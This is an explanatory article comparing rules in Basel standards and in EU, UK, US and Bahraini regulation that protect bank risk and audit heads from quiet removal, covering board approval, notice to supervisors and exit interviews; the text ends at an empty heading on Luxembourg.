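# Removal protections and regulator notification for heads of risk functions

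## The protected posts and the problem of quiet removal

A large bank employs a chief risk officer (CRO), who runs the department that measures and limits its risks, and a head of internal audit, who runs the department that checks whether its controls work. Both officers report things that the bank's executives would sometimes rather keep to themselves, and the executives can often dismiss either one. Since the financial crisis that began in 2007, regulators have adopted rules that make such a dismissal harder, or at least harder to carry out quietly. These rules take five main forms. The board may have to approve the removal beforehand. The bank may have to tell its supervisor that the officer is leaving and why, and it may have to announce the departure publicly. The officer may have a right to speak to the supervisor privately, or may serve a fixed term that the bank can cut short only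 on stated grounds.

### Who does what in a bank

The chief executive, the finance chief, the heads of lending and trading, and other executives run the bank from day to day. *Corporate governance* (2026), a chapter of guidelines from the Basel Committee, the forum in which bank supervisors agree global standards, describes the board as supervising management. The board approves the choice of the chief executive and the heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit. Some countries have a separate supervisory board with no executive role, while others have a single board on which the chief executive may hold a seat. "Approval by the board" can therefore mean approval by a group that includes the person who wants to remove the CRO.

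A supervisor is a public authority outside the bank, such as the European Central Bank or the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A supervisory board, despite its name, is part of the bank. Under the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), a supervisor should have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records, and should be able to order corrective action, impose sanctions and revoke the bank's licence. A supervisor examines the bank continuously, unlike an authority that only writes rules or sues after the damage is done.

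The chief risk officer (CRO) is a senior manager with overall responsibility for risk management. The board decides roughly how much risk the bank should take. The CRO turns that into limits, such as a ceiling on loans to one industry, and monitors whether the business keeps to them. The CRO also takes part in decisions about new products, capital and pay. To keep the CRO's judgment independent, the Basel Committee advises that a CRO should have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue and should in principle hold no second post, such as finance chief. The CRO should also be able to meet the board or its risk committee without executive directors in the room.

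Banks and supervisors usually describe the division of labour as "three lines of defence". The first line is the businesses that lend and trade, which are responsible for the risks they take. The second line is risk management and compliance, which measure and challenge those risks independently of the businesses. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the whole arrangement works, including the CRO's own department. The second and third lines together are the bank's control functions.

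The head of internal audit works mainly for the board. The Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) states that internal audit should be accountable to the board and independent of the activities it audits. Few executives welcome an audit report on their own area, which may conclude that a trading desk has been breaking its limits for a year or that the CRO's risk models are wrong.

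### Why quiet removal is a problem

The CRO and the head of internal audit formally answer to the board, but the chief executive sees them every week and has a large say in their pay, budgets and prospects. The board meets far less often and depends on senior management for most of its information, so when a chief executive proposes to replace the CRO, the directors may hear only the chief executive's case for it. A CRO who expects this has a reason to soften the next warning, even if nobody has threatened them.

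CROs leave because they retire, because another bank pays more, because they are bad at the job, or because they were right about a problem that would cost the bank money. A bank can announce all four kinds of departure with the same brief statement of thanks, which leaves depositors, investors and the supervisor unable to tell them apart. The rules aim to make the bank explain a removal to somebody who does not depend on the chief executive. They do not forbid removal, because a weak CRO is a danger to a bank and the board needs to be able to act.

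### An invented dismissal, month by month

Suppose a mid-sized bank caps its commercial property loans at £8 billion. In January the head of lending asks to raise the cap to £11 billion. The CRO, two years into the job, opposes the increase because she calculates that a sharp fall in property prices would then cost the bank about a third of its capital. The chief executive supports it because the year's profit target depends on it.

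In February the CRO writes a paper for the board's risk committee. The chief executive's office asks for a shorter version, and the one that reaches the directors has the loss estimate in an appendix. A CRO with private access to the supervisor, who can call without permission and talk without an executive listening, could describe both the loans and the edited paper while still in office. The supervisor would then know about the dispute months before anyone mentioned a departure, and could check any later explanation against the CRO's account.

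By April the chief executive has decided that the CRO must go, and tells the chair that the CRO is "not commercial enough". A fixed term would make this harder. If the CRO had three years left, and the bank could end the term early only for misconduct or incapacity, a disagreement about property lending would not be grounds for removal. The chief executive would have to wait, find a valid ground, or persuade the CRO to leave.

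Banks usually remove a CRO by persuasion, because it is cheap. In May the head of personnel offers the CRO a year's pay in exchange for a resignation, an agreed statement and silence about the bank's affairs. A requirement of board approval should apply before anyone makes this offer. The directors would then have to vote, and before voting they could ask why, read the February paper in full and call the CRO in. But if the rule covers only dismissals, the bank's lawyers can reply that it doesn't apply because the CRO is resigning. Resignation under pressure is the most common form of disguised removal, meaning removal without a formal dismissal, and it strains every one of the protections.

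The CRO signs in early June. With a duty to notify and give reasons, the bank would now have to write to the supervisor, and a false reason would carry some risk, since the supervisor could ask for the CRO's account. Without the duty, the supervisor might learn of the change from a new name on an organisation chart. A week later, the bank may announce publicly that the CRO is leaving "to pursue other interests". A disclosure rule guarantees that investors and journalists learn of the departure and can ask questions. Whether they learn the cause depends on whether the bank must also publish its reasons.

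In July, while a deputy is filling in, the board raises the ceiling to £11 billion. The new CRO arrives in September, finds the February paper in the files, and learns what happened to its author. By then the bank has made many of the new loans. The supervisor can still order the bank to stop lending, but only if somebody has told the supervisor what the argument was about.

### The Basel rule

The closest thing to a model text is one criterion in the Core Principles, the Basel Committee's minimum standards for banking supervision. Essential criterion 11 of Principle 15, on risk management, directs supervisors to require a CRO or equivalent at larger and more complex banks. Under the criterion, if such a bank removes its CRO "for any reason", it should do so "with the prior approval of the board", and the removal "generally should be disclosed publicly". The bank should also discuss its reasons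 with the supervisor.

The criterion thus calls for board approval, public disclosure and an explanation to the supervisor. The word "generally" allows exceptions without specifying them. The bank has to disclose the removal but discuss its reasons only with the supervisor. The criterion sets no deadline for that discussion, so a bank could hold it after the CRO has left. It applies only if the CRO is "removed", and the invented bank's lawyers would say that a resignation is not a removal. It also covers only the CRO; the Committee treats heads of internal audit in a separate chapter.

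Private access and fixed terms are missing. The supervisor's power to see any member of staff comes close to private access, but it doesn't give the CRO a right to start the conversation. The Basel Committee's governance guidelines add a general protection for whistleblowers, under which any employee should be able to raise material concerns with the supervisor without reprisal.

The absence of a fixed term is more striking because the Basel Committee recommends one for the heads of supervisory authorities. Under Principle 2, they should serve a minimum term and be removed during it only for reasons specified in law, for incapacity or for misconduct, and the reasons should be published. The Committee evidently regards those safeguards as necessary for independence from governments, but it asks for none of them to protect the CRO's independence from a chief executive. The difference is defensible,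 since a bank is a private employer and has to work with its managers, but the CRO's protection is clearly weaker.

Paragraph 10.107 of the governance guidelines contains a second version of the rule. It is so similar to criterion 11 that people treat the two as one rule, but the wording differs in important ways. The comparison below uses the January 2026 draft of paragraph 10.107.

| | Core Principles, criterion 11 | Guidelines, paragraph 10.107 |
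|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Removal for any reason | Appointment, dismissal and "other changes" to the post |
| Who approves | The board, beforehand | The board or its risk committee, with no timing given |
| Public disclosure | "Generally" | Every removal, with no exception stated |
| Supervisor | The bank discusses its reasons | The bank discusses its reasons |
| Pay and budget | Not mentioned | The board or risk committee reviews and approves |

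Each version is stronger in places. Only criterion 11 includes the word "prior", without which a board might ratify a removal that has already happened. Paragraph 10.107 covers more forms of disguised removal. A chief executive who leaves the CRO in post but moves half the department elsewhere has arguably made one of the "other changes", and one who cuts the CRO's bonus or staff needs the directors' approval. Approval by the risk committee could strengthen or weaken the protection, because the committee is smaller than the board but its members are probably the directors who know the CRO's work best.

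### Where the rule came from

The rule goes back at least to October 2010. The Basel Committee had issued guidance on bank governance in 1999 and revised it in 2006, but its own summary of the main points of the 2006 text does not mention CROs. *Principles for enhancing corporate governance* (2010) blamed the financial crisis partly on weak board oversight of senior management and inadequate risk management. Paragraph 74 contains all three parts of the present rule in almost the same words, including "prior" and "generally". The Committee still accepted that the CRO could report to the chief executive, as long as the CRO also had direct access to the board. The current guidelines have the CRO report directly to the board or its risk committee.

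In 2010 this was only guidance. Two years later, the Committee copied the paragraph into its revised Core Principles as criterion 10 of Principle 15. Supervisors and central bankers representing more than 100 countries endorsed the revision in Istanbul, according to the Basel Committee's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2012). The wording has barely changed since. The Basel Committee's *Comparison between the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Core Principles* sets the old text beside the draft of the latest revision, and the only changes to the removal rule are that it becomes criterion 11 and "their" replaces "his/her". The current version of the Core Principles took effect on 25 April 2024.

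In July 2015 the Basel Committee replaced its 2010 principles. The FSI's summary of the new principles already includes the approval of "other changes" and the option of using the risk committee. Paragraph 10.107 derives from that 2015 text. The consultation paper *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (February 2026) presented the new chapters as a reorganisation of old guidance with no new expectations. In November 2026 the Bank of Japan announced that the Committee had finalised the chapters.

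### What force the rule has

None of these texts is law. The Basel Committee has no authority over states and acknowledges that its decisions "have no legal force". A rule on CROs binds a bank only once a country's legislature or supervisor has adopted it.

The two versions still differ in rank. The Core Principles are a standard that applies to all countries and all banks. The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* explain that assessors use the Core Principles to judge how well a country supervises its banks, generally under the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank run. The Committee expects its members to observe the guidelines, but guidelines are outside those assessments and outside the Committee's own programme for checking whether members have adopted its standards.

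Even under the Core Principles, countries face only modest pressure to adopt the removal rule. An assessor looks at a country's whole system of supervision, and the rule is half of one criterion out of fifteen under one principle out of 29. A country could omit it and still receive a respectable assessment. Assessors also don't decide individual cases, so a CRO whose bank ignored the rule could not appeal to the Basel Committee. A dismissed CRO would have to rely on national or EU law, where the requirement of board approval has been adopted most widely, with versions in both the EU and the US.

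## Board approval before removal

The EU, the UK and the US each have their own version of the Basel rule that a bank's board must approve the removal of its chief risk officer (CRO). All three are short and leave out most of the procedure. None specifies who may propose a removal, so in practice the chief executive usually does. None requires the bank to give the directors written reasons, or the directors to hear the CRO before they vote. A board can therefore comply by approving, without scrutiny, a recommendation it first saw that morning. The rules do specify which directors decide and, in Europe, that they must decide before the removal.

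### Which directors vote

An example board has three executives (the chief executive, the finance chief and the head of lending) and eight non-executives. The chief executive wants to remove the CRO, and the other two executives will vote the same way. If the full board decides by simple majority, removal takes six of the eleven votes, so the chief executive has to persuade three non-executives. If only the non-executives vote, the chief executive has to persuade five. If a risk committee of four non-executives decides, the chief executive again has to persuade three, but all three must come from the directors who read the CRO's reports every quarter.

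A vote of the full board also includes people with a stake in the result. The head of lending may vote on removing the officer who refused to raise the lending limit. The bank's policy on conflicts of interest might require the head of lending to abstain, but the removal rules do not.

A risk committee is easier to pack than a vote of all the non-executives, because it has few members and the board usually chooses them. A chair who sides with the chief executive can rotate a sceptic off the committee a month before the vote.

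### The EU rule

The EU made approval a legal requirement in 2013. Article 76(5) of that year's banking directive forbids a bank to remove its head of risk management "without prior approval of the management body in its supervisory function". The directive did not extend this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit, although EU guidelines recommended that banks treat them the same way.

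Directive 2024/1619, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2013/36/EU* (2024), closed that gap by adding Article 76(6), which extends the approval rule to the heads of all three control functions: risk management, compliance and internal audit. The new rule has applied since January 2026, through the national laws that put the directive into effect.

The new paragraph also makes the posts harder to eliminate. Each head must be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for the function, and a bank may not combine internal audit with any other business line or control function. A bank too small or simple to need a separate head of risk or compliance may give the job to a senior person with other duties, provided that person has the skills and time for it and no conflict of interest.

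The "management body" is the board, and its "supervisory function" is the work of overseeing the executives. In a country with two-tier boards, such as Germany, the phrase refers to the supervisory board. Its meaning is less clear in a country with single boards. The European Banking Federation's *EBF Comments on the EBA Guidelines on Internal Governance* (2025) argue that the law in several member states places both functions in one body, so duties cannot feasibly be assigned to the non-executives alone. On that view, a bank in such a country could claim that its whole board gives the approval, with the chief executive voting. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose. The better reading is surely that the non-executives decide, but the directive does not say so explicitly.

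Guidelines could settle the question. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed guidance for national supervisors and banks, has consulted on revising its internal governance guidelines to match the new directive. The draft has separate sections on the heads of the control functions, the functions' independence and combining the functions. It would also delete a sentence telling national authorities to take account of their own law and to specify, where necessary, which body or board members a provision applies to. The Federation wants the sentence restored. An authority could use it to confirm that only non-executives vote on a removal, or to let all members of a single board vote.

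The German Banking Industry Committee, or GBIC (2025), objected to a different deletion in the draft, which drops the word "independent" from one description of the control functions. It said that independence is a fundamental principle under Article 76(5) and (6) and that the text should be consistent about it. Banks submitted these comments in early November 2025. The EBA appears not to have issued a final version since, so banks are applying the new article without finished guidance.

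A bank that skips the vote risks a penalty. The directive requires member states to penalise breaches of the national laws that implement it, and it sets maximum penalties for specific failings, including failure to have the governance arrangements that the supervisor requires. For a bank with an annual net turnover of €2 billion, the highest fine would be €200 million. The supervisor could also impose daily payments of up to about €274,000 until the bank complied, for up to six months. An individual responsible for the breach could face a fine of up to €5 million and a temporary ban from working in banks.

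A fine of that size is unlikely for one missed vote. Supervisors have to weigh the gravity and duration of a breach, and a bank could argue that a single lapse does not mean it lacked governance arrangements. It is also unclear whether the bank would have to reinstate the officer to remedy the breach or only hold the vote it skipped. Article 76 does not make an unapproved dismissal void, so the officer must rely on national company and employment law.

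### The UK rule

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, copied the 2013 rule but left out the words "in its supervisory function". Under the PRA Rulebook's *Risk Committee* page, in the version dated 1 January 2016, a bank may not remove its head of risk "without prior approval of the management body".

A typical UK board includes both executives and non-executives, and the shorter phrase covers all of them. In the example above, the chief executive would need three outside votes instead of five. The PRA may have meant nothing by the omission, since a UK bank has no separate supervisory board. But a few lines earlier on the same page, the PRA gives the risk function a right to report to "the management body in its supervisory function", so it could have used the longer phrase here too.

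The 2016 text protects only the head of risk. The EU extended its own rule to compliance and internal audit after the UK left, and the change does not bind UK banks.

### The US rule

In the US, the rule comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and covers only banks that it supervises, which are those with a national charter. In 2014 the OCC adopted guidelines for such banks with assets of $50 billion or more, as Appendix D to Part 30 of its regulations. In its notice explaining the guidelines, the OCC (2014) calls the CRO the "chief risk executive" and the head of internal audit the "chief audit executive".

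The removal rule is part of the definitions. A risk management unit counts as independent only under a reporting structure in which the board or its risk committee "approves all decisions regarding the appointment or removal" of the chief risk executive. The board or committee also approves the officer's annual pay. For the chief audit executive, the audit committee, not the full board, approves appointment, removal and pay.

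Neither Article 76 nor the PRA rule includes this control over pay. It matters because a chief executive who cannot dismiss an officer may still be able to cut the officer's bonus. However, the American text is looser than the European ones on timing because it lacks the word "prior". It is most naturally read as requiring approval before a decision takes effect, but a bank that obtained the committee's vote a week late could argue that it had complied.

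The definition of the post also limits the protection. A chief risk executive leads an independent risk management unit and sits one level below the chief executive, and a bank may have several. The head of compliance is therefore protected only if that post meets this description. A bank could also insert a new manager between the chief executive and an existing chief risk executive, who would then sit two levels down and arguably lose the protection.

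Appendix D consists of guidelines, not regulations, so the OCC may choose whether to act on a breach. Suppose a bank dismisses its chief risk executive on 1 March without a vote, and examiners find out on 1 May. The OCC can demand a corrective plan, which the bank must submit within 30 days. If the plan is unacceptable, or the bank fails to follow it, the OCC can give notice that it intends to issue an order, and the bank has 14 days to respond. An order is public, and the OCC can enforce it in court or through fines. The OCC can also issue an order immediately and hear the bank's appeal afterwards. Under the ordinary procedure, though, the successor will probably have been in the job for months before the OCC issues an order, and neither procedure gives the dismissed officer a claim.

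Examiners now have less reason to object to a missing board vote. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported that on 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule directing examiners to focus on material financial risks. A missing vote is a procedural fault, and any financial loss from it may appear only years later, when loans that the dismissed officer opposed go bad. The OCC can still enforce Appendix D separately, but an examiner who raises a skipped vote at a profitable bank will be working against the direction of policy.

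The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, which applies to the holding companies that own large banks, does not require the board's risk committee or anyone else to approve the CRO's removal. Its section on risk governance, which LegalFix's *Section 252.33* reproduces, requires an independent risk committee of the board that meets, and receives reports from the CRO, at least quarterly. The committee will therefore know the CRO and notice a departure.

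### The proposal to exempt most US banks

In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the threshold for Appendix D from $50 billion to $700 billion. The OCC (2025) estimated that the number of covered banks would fall from 38 to eight. Some covered banks belong to the same group, so the number of banking groups would fall from 31 to five. The OCC first considered $500 billion, but chose $700 billion to match a recent capital rule for the largest groups. It would keep the power to apply the guidelines to a smaller bank with highly complex or unusually risky operations, but expects to use that power only in extraordinary circumstances.

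The OCC's main reason for exempting smaller banks is that the guidelines are extremely prescriptive and only the largest banks pose enough risk to justify the burden. Exempt banks could design their own risk governance, and their directors would have more time for strategy, major risks and overseeing senior management. Examiners could spend less time on paperwork.

The OCC said boards faced excessive demands, such as having to approve the risk governance framework, the statement of how much risk the bank will accept, and the talent management programme. It did not cite approval of the chief risk executive's removal, but exempt banks would no longer have to meet that requirement either. The proposal asked whether some parts of the guidelines should still apply to exempt banks, so the OCC could keep the removal rule while dropping the others.

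The largest banks want to go further. The Financial Services Forum's *OCC Guidelines for Establishing Heightened Standards for Certain Large Insured National Banks* (2026), a letter on behalf of the eight largest US banking groups, asks the OCC to rescind the guidelines completely or, failing that, to reissue them as non-binding guidance. It argues that the case against prescriptive rules applies to banks of any size, and that Regulation YY and other OCC guidance would remain. That is a fair point about risk committees, but Regulation YY has no rule on removals. The American Bankers Association supported the higher threshold but also preferred full rescission, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges OCC to rescind heightened supervisory standards threshold* (2026).

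Small banks disagreed with the large ones. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA, 2026) called $700 billion far beyond what is appropriate or safe and proposed $100 billion instead. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the proposal's complete withdrawal in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in May. She pointed out that three of the four largest bank failures in US history happened in 2023, at banks in the lower part of the size range that the OCC would exempt.

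Those failures are good evidence that a bank with $100 billion or $200 billion in assets can endanger others. They are weaker evidence for Appendix D, because Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all had state charters and the OCC's guidelines never applied to them. We therefore cannot tell from their collapse whether the guidelines work.

The proposal does not seem to have become final. The OCC's list of bulletins for 2026 contains no final rule on the subject up to 13 November, so the $50 billion threshold appears to remain in force. But the OCC has been willing to abolish guidelines of this kind. In spring 2026 it rescinded another set in Part 30, on how large banks should plan for recovery from severe stress (OCC 2026).

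### The rules compared

Bahrain's rule goes further than the European and American ones. *HC-6.6.13* (2018), in the rulebook of the Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB), requires the board or its risk or audit committee to approve the "appointment, dismissal and other changes to the CRO position". The wording closely follows the Basel guideline, but Bahrain replaced "should" with "must".

A professional standard also covers heads of internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, expects the board to authorise the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive. The standard applies in any industry and country, so it is useful where no law covers the removal. The Institute does not supervise banks and cannot stop a dismissal, but an audit head can cite the standard to the board, and an outside reviewer can report that the company did not follow it.

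| Rule | Posts covered | Who approves a removal | Approval must come first | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 76(5), 2013 | Head of risk | Board in its supervisory function | Yes | Bound banks through national law until the 2024 change |
| EU, Article 76(6), 2024 | Heads of risk, compliance and internal audit | Board in its supervisory function | Yes | Binds banks through national law |
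| UK, PRA rule, 2016 text | Head of risk | Board, with no limit to non-executives | Yes | Binding rule |
| US, Appendix D, risk | Chief risk executives | Board or risk committee | Not stated | Guidelines, enforced at the OCC's discretion |
| US, Appendix D, audit | Chief audit executive | Audit committee | Not stated | Guidelines, enforced at the OCC's discretion |
| US, Regulation YY | None | No approval required | Does not apply | Binding, but without a removal rule |
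| Bahrain, HC-6.6.13, 2018 | CRO, including "other changes" to the post | Board, risk committee or audit committee | Not stated | Binding rule |

### How a chief executive gets round the vote

A chief executive who wants to remove the CRO can most easily get past a board approval requirement by winning the vote. Non-executive directors often owe their seats partly to the chief executive, and may have heard only the chief executive's account of the CRO's work. Appendix D does little to prevent this, because it calls for only two independent directors. A national bank could let its full board decide instead of the risk committee, and most of the votes might then come from people who work for the bank or its parent company.

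An officer who knows the board will vote on their removal can argue against it. Appendix D gives chief risk executives unrestricted access to the board, and Article 76(6) gives the control functions direct access to the board in its supervisory function. The CRO could send the directors the memo that started the dispute and ask to speak before they decide. But no rule in the table requires the bank to warn the officer, who may hear of the proposal only after the board has approved it.

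A chief executive can also act first and ask for approval afterwards. Suppose the CRO loses her building pass on a Friday, the staff learn on Monday that she has left, and the board meets on Thursday. The directors can still formally refuse, but they would have to reinstate an officer who has lost her authority and overrule the chief executive in front of the whole bank. Many directors would see that as a vote of no confidence in the chief executive, and would ratify a dismissal they might have stopped a week earlier.

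The EU and UK rules require prior approval so that the board does not vote after the CRO has already been dismissed, but this only partly works. A bank can still suspend the CRO on full pay while the board considers the matter. A suspension is not a removal, and it may be justified, for example by an allegation of misconduct. But after six weeks under an acting replacement, the directors are in much the same position as if the dismissal had come first. A stricter rule would require the board to approve a suspension as well, or to vote within a few days of it.

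A bank can avoid the board vote by pressuring the head of a risk function to resign. Article 76 and the PRA rule apply when the bank removes someone, and Appendix D covers decisions about "appointment or removal", so a pressured resignation can fall outside the European and American rules, as it can the Basel one.

A bank cannot force people to stay, so requiring the board to approve resignations would not work as it stands. But when someone resigns under pressure, the bank nearly always has to authorise a severance payment, waive the notice period and agree to a confidentiality clause. A rule could reserve those decisions to the non-executive directors whenever the person leaving heads a control function. The directors would then see how much the departure was costing the bank, and could ask why it was paying so much if the person wanted to leave.

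Reorganisation is a slower way to remove a CRO but leaves less evidence. A bank might merge risk and compliance under a new head and tell the current CRO that her job no longer exists. If she loses the post against her will, the EU rule should apply, whatever the bank calls the change. The bank's lawyers would reply that it abolished a position and removed no one. The exception for small and simple banks supports this argument, because it expressly allows them to combine risk or compliance with other senior work. A large bank would have more trouble, since Article 76(6) requires distinct responsibility for each function.

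The officer can also keep the title but lose the authority and resources needed to do the job. A chief executive might transfer the team that checks large loans to the lending department, freeze hiring and stop inviting the CRO to the meetings where managers settle new business. None of these steps is a removal in the ordinary sense, but in the EU they may breach a separate requirement in Article 76(5) that the control functions have sufficient authority, stature and resources. What counts as "sufficient" is a matter of judgment, and an officer who loses one team a year will find it hard to say which loss breached the requirement.

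Of the rules in the table, Bahrain's addresses this best, because it covers "other changes to the CRO position". It also requires the board's remuneration committee to approve the CRO's pay and budget. But the quoted phrase is vague. Read literally, it would require board approval for a change of job title, and a bank will be tempted to read it narrowly. A list of triggering events would be easier to enforce: a change in whom the officer reports to, the transfer of a team out of the function, or a budget cut above a set percentage.

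### The objection that boards should not manage staff

Banks have long complained that rules of this kind turn directors into managers. When the OCC consulted on Appendix D in 2014, some commenters argued that it would distract the board from strategy and oversight by giving it managerial work. The Financial Services Forum repeated the complaint in 2026, saying that mandatory reviews and approvals divert directors from their core responsibilities. It also seems unfair to hold a chief executive responsible for the whole bank's results if they cannot choose their own team.

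In 2014 the OCC accepted part of this. It dropped a requirement that the board or its risk committee approve all material risk policies, because this would be burdensome and managers could do it. It also dropped the requirement that the audit committee approve internal audit's risk assessments. It kept the requirement for approval of the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk and audit executives. The OCC therefore distinguished routine work, which it returned to management, from control over the people who check on management.

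That distinction answers most of the objection. A bank may write dozens of risk policies in a year, but it replaces its CRO only once every few years, so the vote takes little of the board's time. The chief executive is also a reasonable judge of other staff, such as the head of marketing, but has a conflict of interest in judging a CRO who reports that the chief executive's strategy is too risky. Directors already choose and dismiss the chief executive, and the OCC's own 2025 proposal lists oversight of senior management among a board's core responsibilities.

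The worry about responsibility is harder to dismiss. A CRO who knows that the board is reluctant to act may become complacent, or may block sensible business because refusing is safer than agreeing. Under the approval rule, the directors can still remove a poor CRO on the day the chief executive makes the case. But the chief executive can no longer do so alone, so some banks will keep a weak CRO for a few months longer.

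## Telling the supervisor, and the interview with the departing officer

When a board votes on removing a CRO, the decision rests with people who work alongside the chief executive. Regulators in Luxembourg, India and elsewhere also require the bank to notify its supervisor, which involves someone outside the bank. The value of this requirement depends on when the bank must give notice, whether it must give reasons, whether the supervisor also hears from the officer, and whether the supervisor can block the removal.

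### What a supervisor can do with a notice

At a minimum, the bank writes to the supervisor after the chief risk officer has left, giving the officer's name and the date of departure. The supervisor then knows that the post is vacant and can ask who is filling it. An examiner may wonder why the officer left after two years, but the letter gives no reason that the examiner could check.

A letter that gives reasons for the removal is more useful than one that only reports it, mainly because the supervisor can check whether the reasons are true. Suppose the bank writes that its chief risk officer managed her department badly. The examiner can ask for her last two appraisals, and if both are good, the bank has to explain why it misled its supervisor. Most banks would find that harder than discussing a change of personnel.

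Notice before the removal lets the supervisor act before the board has voted, while the officer still has her staff, papers and building pass. The supervisor can ring the chair and ask whether the directors have read the paper that started the dispute. The supervisor cannot forbid the vote, but most boards would hesitate to hold it the morning after such a call. Congress gets similar notice before a US president removes an inspector general, the official who audits a federal agency from within. The drawback is delay, because a bank that suspects its head of internal audit of fraud needs to lock that person out immediately.

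All these notices come from the bank, and so from people who wanted the officer removed or went along with it. An interview with the officer gives the supervisor a second account to compare with the bank's. The interview is useful even after the removal, because the officer knows which papers the supervisor should ask for.

If the supervisor can also object to the removal, the notice becomes a request for permission. The supervisor then has to judge how well the officer does the job, and if it blocks the removal of someone who turns out to be incompetent, it shares the blame. Bahrain's central bank proposed giving itself that power in 2014 and dropped the idea within weeks.

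### Different Basel rules for different officers

The Basel Committee's guidelines treat the heads of the three control functions differently, with the most detailed rule covering the head of internal audit. Under paragraph 10.88 of the Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), the supervisor should learn whenever the head of internal audit "ceases to act in this capacity", and in what circumstances. The supervisor should then consider meeting the former head to discuss the reasons for leaving.

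The phrase "ceases to act" covers a resignation under pressure or a transfer to another job, and is broader than most removal rules. The supervisor need only "consider" a meeting with the departing auditor, so a supervisor who briefly considers one and decides against it has followed the guideline. The paragraph also does not specify who reports the departure. For a new appointment, the audit committee or senior management should inform the supervisor. If senior management also reports departures, the supervisor hears the account from the executives whose work the auditor was criticising.

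In Principle 10 of its governance guidelines, the Basel Committee also advises that a bank that removes its head of internal audit should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with the supervisor. This rule is narrower than the first because it applies only to removals, but it does oblige the bank to have the discussion.

Principle 9, on compliance, has no removal rule, but a separate chapter, the Basel Committee's *Compliance functions* (2026), fills the gap. Under that chapter, a bank should tell both the supervisor and the board when the head of compliance takes up or leaves the post, and should give the reasons for a departure. An international bank should also tell the host country's supervisor when a local head of compliance leaves. It is odd that the bank should have to tell its own board, because this implies that managers may replace the head of compliance and inform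 the directors afterwards, which a bank in the EU can no longer do.

The guidelines on telling the supervisor are weakest for the CRO, because they call for a discussion only when the CRO is removed. A bank should send the supervisor a notice with reasons when a head of compliance resigns, but it need not tell the supervisor anything under the guidelines when a CRO does. This difference is probably a drafting accident, because the Committee assembled the chapters from papers it had written years apart.

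A supervisor who is concerned by what they hear has several options. Under the audit chapter, they should formally report weaknesses in internal audit to the board, and can demand a written plan for fixing them. The governance guidelines go further and envisage a power to compel changes in the board or senior management, so in an extreme case a supervisor could make a bank replace the chief executive who forced the officer out. The guidelines do not give the supervisor a way to reinstate the officer.

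### Bahrain's promise of an interview

The Central Bank of Bahrain once made the Basel Committee's suggestion a commitment. Its *HC-6.5.44* (2018) stated that when a head of internal audit ceased to act, the central bank "will meet with him/her to discuss the reasons".

If the rule says the supervisor "will" interview every departing head of audit, rather than "should consider" doing so, the officer does not have to request an interview, and attending one is no sign of disloyalty. The bank cannot read the invitation as an accusation. The chief executive also knows, before proposing the removal, that the supervisor will hear the officer's account. The work is modest. In a country with 30 banks whose heads of audit stay for five years on average, the supervisor would hold about six interviews a year.

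The rule did not last. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *HC-A Introduction* (2023) states that rewritten governance rules for conventional banks replaced the old set on 1 October 2023. The new section on audit, *HC-10.1 Internal Audit* (2023), does not promise an interview, but it allows the central bank to contact the head of internal audit "at its own discretion" about material concerns.

Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *HC-3.4 Audit Committee* (2023), a bank must now discuss with the central bank its reasons for dismissing the head of internal audit or compliance. This replaces the interview with the departing officer, so the central bank hears from the employer instead, and only after a dismissal, whereas the old rule covered any departure. The consultation draft of the new rules, the Central Bank of Bahrain's *High-Level Controls* (2022), had a matching duty for CROs. It covered the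 CRO's "appointment or removal" but left out the phrase "other changes", which had made the 2018 rule on CROs unusually wide.

The central bank described the new rules as consistent with the Basel Committee's 2015 governance principles. That may explain the change, since the Committee suggests an interview in its guidance on internal audit but not in its governance principles. The earlier requirement was the one clear example of a supervisor binding itself to hear the officer, and it is no longer in force.

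### The veto that Bahrain dropped

In February 2014 the same central bank had proposed a much stronger rule. A bank would have needed the central bank's written approval before dismissing or suspending anyone in internal audit, risk management, compliance, anti-money-laundering or internal Shari'a review (the check that an Islamic bank's business follows religious law), and could not have told the person until the approval arrived. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Prior Approval Required for Dismissal of Persons in Control Functions* (2014) consists mostly of the banks' replies and records that the proposal was dropped.

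Many banks argued that dismissals were a matter for the board that the shareholders had elected. One complained that an officer whom the central bank kept in place would be "more like an employee of the CBB being paid by the bank". Another pointed out that labour law gave employers a strict timetable for investigating and punishing misconduct, so a slow approval could leave a bank unable to discipline a guilty employee. Standard Chartered asked whether the central bank meant to review a bank's performance assessments whenever the bank dismissed somebody for poor work.

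Some respondents offered compromises. One would have accepted the veto if ten days' silence counted as consent. Another suggested that banks give advance notice and let the central bank hold an exit interview. A third proposed that the central bank hear the dismissed officer first, and then the chief executive or the chair of the relevant committee. The central bank told nearly all of them that banks would still have to notify it but would not need its approval.

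The practical objections were sound, but most of them concerned the breadth of the proposal, which covered the most junior auditor as well as the head of the department, and suspensions as well as dismissals. A veto confined to the three heads, with freedom to suspend and a ten-day limit, would have met most of these objections. It would not have answered the complaint about the central bank's "employee", because a chief executive could still ignore a CRO whom the supervisor had ordered the bank to keep.

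The consultation improved the notice duty. One respondent warned that a bank could pressure an unwanted employee into resigning, "which is technically not a dismissal", and the central bank widened the wording to include resignations. The central bank also confirmed that banks would have to report internal transfers.

The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Other Notifications* (2011), as amended in 2014 and 2023, requires banks to give written notice, with the reason, whenever they dismiss or suspend staff in the control functions. The central bank's *FP-3.1.3* (2025) requires notice to arrive within five working days when a senior manager resigns, or when the bank suspends, dismisses or transfers one. The five-day rule does not itself require a reason, so a resignation notice may contain little more than the manager's name.

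### Luxembourg: the documents as well as the reasons

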